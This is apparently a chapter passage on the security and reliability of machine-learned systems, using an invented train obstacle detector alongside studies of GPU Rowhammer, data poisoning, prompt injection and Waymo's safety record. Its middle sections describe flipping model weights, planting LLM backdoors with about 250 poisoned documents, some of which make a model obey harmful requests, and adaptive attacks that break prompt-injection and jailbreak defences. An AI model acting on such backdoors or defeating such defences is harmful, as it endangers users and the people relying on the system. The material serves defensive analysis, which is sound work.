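An attacker can deliberately flip a damaging bit by exploiting Rowhammer, a weakness of computer memory in which rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in nearby rows. This lets a program corrupt data it has no permission to change. Researchers had known about Rowhammer in the memory of ordinary processors for more than a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics processor, the NVIDIA RTX A6000.

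They found only eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested. They used four of these bits against five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each combination of bit and classifier, they made 50 attempts, each affecting a different weight, and reported the worst result.

Two of the four bits were the highest exponent bit of a weight. Flipping either one cut the average accuracy of the five classifiers from 71.3% to less than 0.1%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The most accurate classifier fell from 80.3% to 0.08% with one flip and 0.02% with the other. The other two bits were in the fraction part of a weight, and flipping them lowered average accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

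This agrees with the earlier calculations for accidental flips. In the 16-bit format, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. The attackers could not freely choose which bit to flip, but they could repeat the attack until it changed a weight that mattered. With one of the two damaging bits, eight attempts were enough to reduce the classifiers' accuracy by more than 99% on average.

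The attack required the attacker's program to share the GPU with the victim's and the memory's error correction to be off. The researchers saw no bit flips on the other two GPU models they tested.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). This would have stopped the attack, because all eight bit flips were single-bit errors, which error correction repairs. But it uses about 6.5% of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in tests by Lin and colleagues. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers left error correction off by default.

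The advice was sufficient for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) strengthened the attack and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction off, compared with 16 in the original attack. With so many flips, some fall within the same protected block of data. The paper reports 387 cases of two flips in a block, which error correction can detect but not repair. It also reports two cases of three flips, which error correction can mistake for a smaller error and "correct" to another wrong value. Independent random flips would very rarely coincide like this.

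They then attacked an A6000 with error correction on. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error disabled the GPU until someone reset it. They also showed that an ordinary user's program could gain full administrative control. Someone with such control over the invented detector's computer could simply replace the weights.

NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The company still recommends error correction, but the research computing consortium OSG (2026) relays NVIDIA's warning that it is not a complete defence by itself. NVIDIA now also advises customers to restrict the GPU's access to the host computer's memory, monitor memory errors and review who shares each GPU. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem, and The Next Web reports that the researchers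 consider a complete fix impossible without new hardware.

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, which would be quite difficult on the invented train. Its computer runs only the operator's software, so the attacker would have to break in first. The rented GPUs that the engineers use to train and test the network are more exposed, especially if other customers share them.

### How little poisoned data is needed

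An attacker who cannot access the computer may still be able to poison the training data. Researchers used to assume that this required control of a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They were trying to create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

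To test the attack, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much less predictable the trigger made its text. They counted an increase of more than 50 on their scale as a success. The increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about the same.

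The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused, which is more serious than producing gibberish. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened when training continued on clean data. Later training might therefore remove some backdoors, but the researchers did not find a reliable rule for how long they last.

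The figure of 250 comes from language models and may not apply to an obstacle detector, but it suggests that poisoning even a small percentage of the training data could be enough to plant a backdoor. If the invented detector had 10 million training pictures and 250 were poisoned, engineers who inspected 1,000 random pictures would have a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The recall tests would also miss the backdoor if it affected only pictures containing the trigger.

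### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Many developers have tried to make the model resist attacks, or to add a filter that recognises them. These defences often do well until someone designs an attack specifically for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines 12 recent defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the developer's restrictions. The researchers broke all 12 and checked by hand that the attacks had not merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives the success rates as above 90%, though the original paper cautions against comparing its figures across defences because the tests differed.

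*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) directly measures the effect of adaptation by comparing a fixed attack on web agents with one adapted to the defence. Web agents are programs in which a model looks at web pages and acts on them for a user. Both attacks used pop-ups that the agent saw on the page. The table shows how often each attack compromised the agent in four cases where the fixed attack had been less effective.

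| Defence | Type of agent | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| ICD | Computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Averaged over all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded in about 92% of cases on both types of agent. SnapGuard stopped about one in five attacks when the attacker knew about it, but a buyer who had only the first figure would have thought it stopped about five in six.

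Defences in image recognition have also failed repeatedly. Vassilev and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 more defences. Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have held up better: training on adversarial examples, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

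### Attacks on physical objects

An attacker who wants to fool a train's camera usually can't edit its images, so they have to change something in front of the camera. The change has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a well-known test in which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on real road signs and made a classifier misread them under a range of physical conditions. A later attack on road signs, called ShapeShifter, targeted object detectors. These are harder to fool because they examine many overlapping regions of each picture at different scales, and the attack has to succeed in all of them. Vassilev and colleagues also mention altered inputs that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes.

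On the invented line, a board that hides a walker would have to fool the detector in about 24 pictures, taken from 300 metres until the last stopping point. If it had a 90% chance of working in each picture, and the pictures were independent, it would have only an 8% chance of working in all 24. But successive pictures are almost identical, so a board that works in one will probably work in the next, and an attacker can design it for the whole approach. Repeated pictures of the same scene therefore give less protection than they would if they were independent.

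A misread sign in an experiment does not show that a vehicle would crash, because the vehicle may have maps or other sensors that contradict the camera. Real attackers may also prefer simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which criminals had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any mathematical search for the worst case. Ordinary robustness tests cover changes like these, so they offer some protection against an attacker with little skill or patience.

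### Security without an unfoolable model

Security engineers can reply that the failures of these defences are not decisive, because a system can be secure even if someone can fool its model. They rarely assume that any component is perfect, so they try to make attacks harder and limit the harm when one succeeds. For a learned component, this means controlling who can access it, recording where its data came from, checking its inputs and restricting what its outputs can do.

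Recent tests on language models support this reply. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The attacks came from an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

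A new attacker may try something that the automated one never did, so those 15,000 attacks can't be treated as a random sample of all future ones. The usual statistical bound, which would put the leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, therefore doesn't apply. The task also suits a filter, because a program can be given the secret to search for.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded in 58% of trials in a messaging application and 19% in a banking one. With Progent, the average success rate across three applications was 4.2% for a standard attack and 2.6% for an adaptive one. The researchers point out that they used a single weak attack on one weak model, so the low rates may be due as much to the attack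 as to the defence.

Imperfect defences are useful too. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge in which people tried to manipulate an email assistant and could adapt their attempts, detectors blocked many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This reduces harm when each successful attack does limited damage, but it is less reassuring when a single one can kill someone.

How well the same measures would protect the invented train depends on the attack. Access control is the strongest of them. If only authorised software can run on the train's computer, an outsider cannot flip bits in its memory from a neighbouring program or replace the weights. The engineers also need a check that detects deliberate changes. A checksum reveals accidental damage to the weights, but an attacker who can rewrite the weights can often rewrite the checksum too. A digital signature, which only the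 holder of a secret key can produce, avoids this problem if the operator keeps the key off the train. The computer would have to repeat the check during operation, because verifying the signature at start-up cannot detect a bit that flips later.

Provenance records help against poisoning. The railway can restrict its training data to pictures from its own cameras, which is hardly an option for a developer who trains on the public web. If the engineers discover a dishonest supplier, they can also use the records to identify which pictures to remove. The records offer less protection if someone has infiltrated a trusted contractor, a possibility that Souly and colleagues raise for fine-tuning data.

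None of these measures stops an attack that uses a board beside the track. The line is open to the public, so access control cannot keep an attacker out of the camera's view. Input checks may catch a crude board, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recognising adversarial examples is as difficult as building a model that resists them.

Limiting the model's actions also works less well here than for an email assistant. An email assistant can do most of its work without permission to send money or delete files, so its designers can withhold that permission. The invented detector's dangerous output, "clear track", is also its normal output, and the train cannot run without acting on it. The designers can still design the brake logic so that the detector can apply the brakes but never cancel another sensor's braking command. If the second sensor is a radar, the attacker would need to hide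 the walker from both. Without a second sensor, the remaining option is to run the train slowly enough that a person the detector misses is less likely to die if hit.

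## Reliability and how much testing can show

A walker the detector misses is more likely to survive if the train is moving slowly, but the operator still needs to know how often the detector will miss someone. Engineers can measure the detector's reliability over time or per demand.

### Failures per hour and failures per demand

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is:

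> R(t) = e^(−λt)

This can be derived by dividing the t hours into n short steps. The probability of a failure in each step is about λt/n, so the probability of no failure in any step is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter.

Suppose the invented detector causes a needless emergency stop once every 10,000 hours on average, so λ is 10⁻⁴ per hour. In a month of 360 running hours, the probability of no needless stop is e^(−0.036), or 96.5%. Over 10,000 hours, the mean time to failure, that probability is only 37%, so the detector will probably cause a needless stop before then.

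Software does not wear out, but it can be given a failure rate because its inputs are random, as Butler and Finelli explain in the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program with a design fault fails whenever a triggering input arrives, and nobody can predict when that will be. If K inputs arrive per hour and each has a probability p of causing a failure, the failure rate is Kp. The same applies to a neural network with fixed weights. The rate stays constant only while the mix of inputs does, so a detector that fails more often in low sun will have a higher failure rate in winter.

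The right measure of reliability depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a failure rate for systems that continuously control a dangerous process. For a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, they suggest the probability of failure on demand. The invented detector needs a failure rate for needless stops, which can happen at any time, and a probability of failure on demand for missed walkers, which can happen only when a walker is present. A demand here is one whole encounter with an obstacle, and the detector fails if it does not trigger the brakes before the last stopping point.

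### The operational profile

A system's operational profile is the set of situations it meets in use and the probability of each. Littlewood and Strigini warn that tests predict reliability in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of this profile. Strictly speaking, a product's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment.

The table shows how much the mix can matter. All its figures are invented.

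| Obstacle | Share of test encounters | Share of encounters in service | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing or walking | 80% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Fallen tree | 15% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Person sitting or lying on the track | 5% | 30% | 1% |

Multiplying each share by the probability of a miss and adding the results gives an overall miss rate of 0.073% in the test and 0.325% in service. The same detector therefore misses about one obstacle in 1,400 during the test and about one in 300 in service.

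Test-set accuracy also differs from reliability because errors cluster. The camera takes about 24 pictures of a walker before the last stopping point, and they are nearly identical, so together they are much closer to one test than to 24. A test set of 30,000 pictures might contain only 1,250 encounters.

Other errors do not affect braking. The train still stops if the detector gives a score of 0.6 where 0.95 would be right, or if it misses the walker in the first few pictures and then finds them. Accuracy per picture can therefore make the detector look either better or worse than it is.

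### The rule of three

Suppose the detector misses each obstacle with probability p and the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It also gives the rule of three, which states that n demands without a failure support a failure probability of at most about 3/n.

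To show with 95% confidence that a hypothetical obstacle detector has a miss probability of at most 10⁻⁴, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The 95% means that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing the test with no misses, not that the tested detector has a 95% chance of being good enough. If the detector misses one obstacle during the test, the engineers need about 47,000 encounters in total to support the same claim.

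Real encounters accumulate slowly. If each of 500 trains met one obstacle a month, the fleet would need five years to collect 30,000 encounters, and the engineers would need new evidence after an update to the network. They could stage encounters with dummies much faster, but they would have to show that the mix of staged encounters matches the operational profile.

For a failure rate of λ per hour, the same calculation gives 3/λ hours of operation without a failure. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a common requirement for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, takes about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years. The invented fleet, running 12 hours a day, would need almost 1,400 years to accumulate those hours.

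### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli used calculations like these to argue that nobody can demonstrate ultra-high reliability by testing software as a black box. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

They also examined a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model, in which testers remove each bug as they find it, record how the failure probability falls and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the testers removed its first six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required level after they had removed 23 bugs, but the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.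 For the other five programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Combining several versions of a program does not avoid the problem, because showing that they rarely fail together takes just as much testing.

Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a system that handles one input a day if each test takes a tenth of a second. The exception does not cover the invented detector. Demands on it are rare, but it processes ten pictures a second, and each realistic encounter takes far longer than a tenth of a second to stage.

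Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a system should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it survives another t hours is:

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is only 50%. Showing that it has a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without a failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

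They then looked for evidence that could close the gap. A developer's good record adds less than one might hope. If all n systems built with a method have been satisfactory, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too. After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance that the next system falls short. Formal proofs also help, but they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim, though in their judgment not a much stronger one.

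Such systems may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that some products, including some with complex software, have achieved very high reliability over years of use, but they argue that nobody could have justified confidence in that reliability beforehand. They do not consider the requirements absurd, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

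Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, while others cite the 1993 papers to defend certifying aircraft software without them. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions because, without probabilities, nobody can determine which development practices reduce accidents. They also deny having set a universal numerical limit, since what testing can support depends on the system and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that reliability can be measured in some cases. Because measurement is not always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

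### How many miles a driverless car needs

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They used 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States. The table shows how many miles driverless cars would need to cover to support three claims, each at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
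|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row comes from the rule of three. For the second row, the margin of error on a count of x events is about 1.96√x, which is 20% of x when x is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. The third row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.

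A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances given for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they sell the cars. The required distance rises sharply as the improvement gets smaller. Showing that the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

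### Three replies

Simulation removes the limit on the number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept that computers are now cheap enough for developers to run very long tests on simulated machines. But the simulation may not be faithful, and the program that judges the results may be incorrect.

Suppose a train's obstacle detector handles 100 million simulated encounters without a miss. By the rule of three, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss probability in the simulator is below 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if they think there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some effect, such as frost on the lens, that makes the real detector miss one obstacle in 1,000, their estimate of the miss probability per encounter must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵, however many more simulations they run.

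Simulation is more convincing when it shows that a system is poor. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. They found one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate, and the system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. With a crash rate this high, a modest error in the simulator would not change the conclusion.

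**Bayesian arguments** combine test results with what the engineers already have reason to believe. Suppose they are 90% sure that the detector misses one obstacle in a million, and think there is a 10% chance that it misses one in 1,000. The worse detector would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss only 5% of the time. After such a test, the probability that they have the worse detector falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the overall probability of a miss is about 6.5 in a million. With the rule of three alone, they could claim only that the detector misses at most one obstacle in 1,000.

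The improvement depends on the initial beliefs, which ruled out everything between the two values. If the engineers' doubt instead concerned a rate of one in 10,000, the same clean test would reduce it only from 10% to 7.6%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific foundation. The result describes what an assessor can know, and *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes this from the system's true failure probability.

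Good development practice, a promising source of prior belief, is hard to use for learned components. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini treat it as evidence that software may contain no faults, since practices such as proof and review aim to remove faults, not to achieve a particular failure rate. A small shutdown program might plausibly be free of faults, but developers of a neural network expect it to make some mistakes, so they can hardly assign much probability to its being free of faults.

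**Assessment by region** divides the operational domain into parts, estimates the failure probability in each and weights the results by the operational profile. The earlier table of obstacles is a simple example. If walkers become more common on the line, the engineers can change the weights without repeating the tests. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers the related insurance problem of how much weight to give a past driving record once the operating conditions change.

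This method makes results easier to reuse, but it does not reduce the total amount of testing. Suppose 1% of encounters involve a person lying down, and the engineers want to support an overall miss probability of 10⁻⁴. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these people takes 3,000 encounters without a miss, and limits their contribution to the overall probability to 10⁻⁵. The other encounters must then contribute less than 9 × 10⁻⁵, and showing this takes about 33,000 more without a miss. The total of 36,000 exceeds the original 30,000, and the confidence that both limits hold is only about 90%.

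The method also assumes that the engineers know the shares, have left out no region and have drawn each region so that its tests represent everything in it. The last assumption calls for caution because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, digital systems can respond very differently to similar inputs, so success on one input is weak evidence about its neighbours. Adversarial examples show that neural networks have the same problem.

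### The operating record of driverless cars

The newest large record comes from cars already in service. *Safety Impact* reports that Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

The next table shows the main results. The counts are calculated from the published rates and reductions. The confidence intervals are calculated from these counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, with the human rate treated as known exactly.

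| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Crashes between vehicles at junctions account for much of the difference, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. There were 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 involving cyclists against an expected 65. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48%. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total when its rate falls by more than the average. Front-to-rear crashes make up a larger share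 because their rate fell by less. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those where another driver runs into the back of a Waymo car. For airbag deployments in head-on and secondary crashes, the difference from human drivers was not statistically significant.

The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo adjusts the human rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust it for the time of day. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent car models, so its newer cars do not explain the result.

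Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of human drivers' crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo publishes the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that US regulators require and provides data for others to check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, and Waymo uses the same methods on its current page.

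The record gives strong evidence about crashes with any injury and crashes that set off an airbag. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is also clear, but the estimate of its size is based on three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as unknown until it gets the report, so one late report could change the count by a third.

Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock required using that rate. The results also exclude motorways and come from cities with little snow.

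The record also does not overturn the 1993 argument. Waymo collected the evidence while carrying the public, after it had already decided by other means that the cars were safe enough. The data also combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and it relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

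The invented detector should give the same answer each time it is given the same picture. An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, may complete a task on one run and fail on the next. Researchers therefore distinguish the average success rate over all runs from pass^k, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all k runs. Another measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks with at least one success in k runs, which is useful when the user can check the results and discard the failures.

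In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They ran each task 20 times and judged each run mainly by the final state of the databases, so any sequence of actions that led to the correct result counted as a success.

| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 runs |
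|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate is only nine percentage points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on more than two and a half times as many tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks has the same average as one that succeeds half the time on every task. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete only 0.03% of them in all 20 runs. It actually completed 47.5%, so all its failures were on the other 52.5% of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task when it calculates the uncertainty of a score.

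Many of the failed runs in the study by Li and colleagues ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. These failures are unsignalled under the 2004 taxonomy, so an operator who watched only for error messages would miss them.

Consistency across repeated runs varies widely with the task. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best combination of model and software had a 78.8% rate of success on all three runs, across 17 engineering problems. For the coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026), the rate of success on all three runs was typically a third to a half of the rate of success on at least one. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight runs on each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while the most consistent model, Sol, completed eight tasks (32%) every time. Because there were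 so few tasks, the 95% interval around Sol's result is wide, from about 15% to 54%.

*Bank-World* also shows how to estimate the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task, using results from a larger number of runs. If the agent succeeds in c of 8 runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all 8. For six successes and k = 2, this is 15/28, or about 54%.

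*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that never completes a task therefore gets a perfect score, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

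They define reliability more broadly than the 2004 taxonomy does, combining consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They keep the severity of harm out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that large gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability.

Even 20 successes in 20 runs of one task are compatible with a failure probability of up to 14%, by the exact form of the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the probability is below 10⁻⁴ would again take about 30,000 runs without a failure. For an agent in a simulated office, the obstacle is mainly computing cost, and the result would hold for users who behave like the simulated ones.

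## Availability and maintainability

Besides how long a system works before it fails, an operator needs to know how long it then stays out of service, which depends on how easily engineers can repair it. Availability combines the two times:

> availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

To see why, suppose a system fails and returns to service 100 times. It runs for about 100 times the mean time to failure and is down for about 100 times the mean time to repair. Dividing the running time by the total time cancels the 100, which leaves the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the two means.

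Suppose the invented train's detector runs for 1,000 hours on average before it fails. If the cause is usually a broken camera, which staff replace in 2 hours, availability is 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%. If the cause is usually a weakness in the network, engineers may need 500 hours to collect pictures, retrain the network and revalidate it. If the detector is out of use all that time, availability is 1,000/1,500, or 66.7%. To reach 99.8% with repairs this slow, the detector would have to run for 250,000 hours between failures.

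The operator may be able to keep the train running at reduced speed during the repair. The network with the missing labels could not detect a walker beyond 120 metres, but it worked at shorter range. At 50 km/h the train stops in about 96 metres, so once the engineers understand the fault, it can run at that speed while they retrain the network. The formula does not account for this, because it counts each hour as either up or down. The operator could report availability separately for full and reduced speed.

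### What counts as down

A crashed computer is clearly unavailable, but it is less obvious whether a model counts as available when it answers "not sure" or gives wrong answers that no one notices.

In the earlier example, the invented detector refused 30 of 1,000 daylight pictures. If its computer is running 99.8% of the time, it gives a usable answer for 96.8% of the pictures (0.998 × 0.97). A single refusal hardly matters on the train, because the next picture arrives a tenth of a second later. Ten seconds of refusals would force the train to brake, so the operator should count the time during which refusals trigger the fallback. For a doctor who gets one answer per patient, every refusal is a loss of service.

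Refusals can also discard correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that either returns a model's answer or abstains. Its designers set the threshold for abstaining by measuring how many originally correct answers the method would discard on held-out images.

Downtime caused by wrong answers is harder to measure. A detector that gives wrong scores is not ready for correct service, so it is down even while its computer is running. The repair time in the formula should therefore start when the failure starts. Suppose the detector works correctly for 1,000 hours, then gives wrong scores for 100 hours before anyone notices, and takes 2 hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000/1,102, or 90.7%. Availability calculated from the operator's log, which shows 1,100 hours of running and 2 hours of repair, would be 99.8%.

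### When a whole fleet stops

Average availability also does not show whether failures happen together. If each of 500 hypothetical trains has an availability of 99.8% and they fail independently, about one train is out of service at any time. If they all fail together, the average is the same, but the operator loses the whole fleet for nearly nine operating hours a year.

Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark. Some cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo then suspended the service.

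Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. When the city urged residents to stay off the streets, the company paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

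Such a backlog can form suddenly. Suppose a confirmation service can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five. If an outage raises this to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to get an answer. Stopping to ask is a sensible fallback for one car, but it works badly for a fleet when the same event makes many cars ask the same service at once.

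Waymo responded with a software update for the whole fleet that gives the cars information about regional outages, so they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also began revising the confirmation checks to suit the size of the fleet, and promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. Waymo did not say how many cars had stopped or for how long, so its account is not enough to calculate the availability lost.

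Groups of Waymo cars have since stopped for other reasons. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Waymo's crash rates do not measure this kind of failure. Neither event tested the repair for power cuts, but both suggest that fixing one cause of mass stoppages leaves others in place.

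### Why a learned component is hard to repair

When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can often correct the faulty line without affecting anything else, as with the reversed comparison in the invented brake logic. In a neural network, each weight contributes to the answers for many pictures, so a change that corrects one answer can alter others.

The earlier two-input classifier, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, is small enough to show this. Suppose there is an obstacle at the point (1, 0.4). The score there is −0.4, so the classifier wrongly answers "clear". A simple training step adds a quarter of each input to its weight, and a quarter to the constant:

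> 3.25x₁ + 4.1x₂ − 4.75

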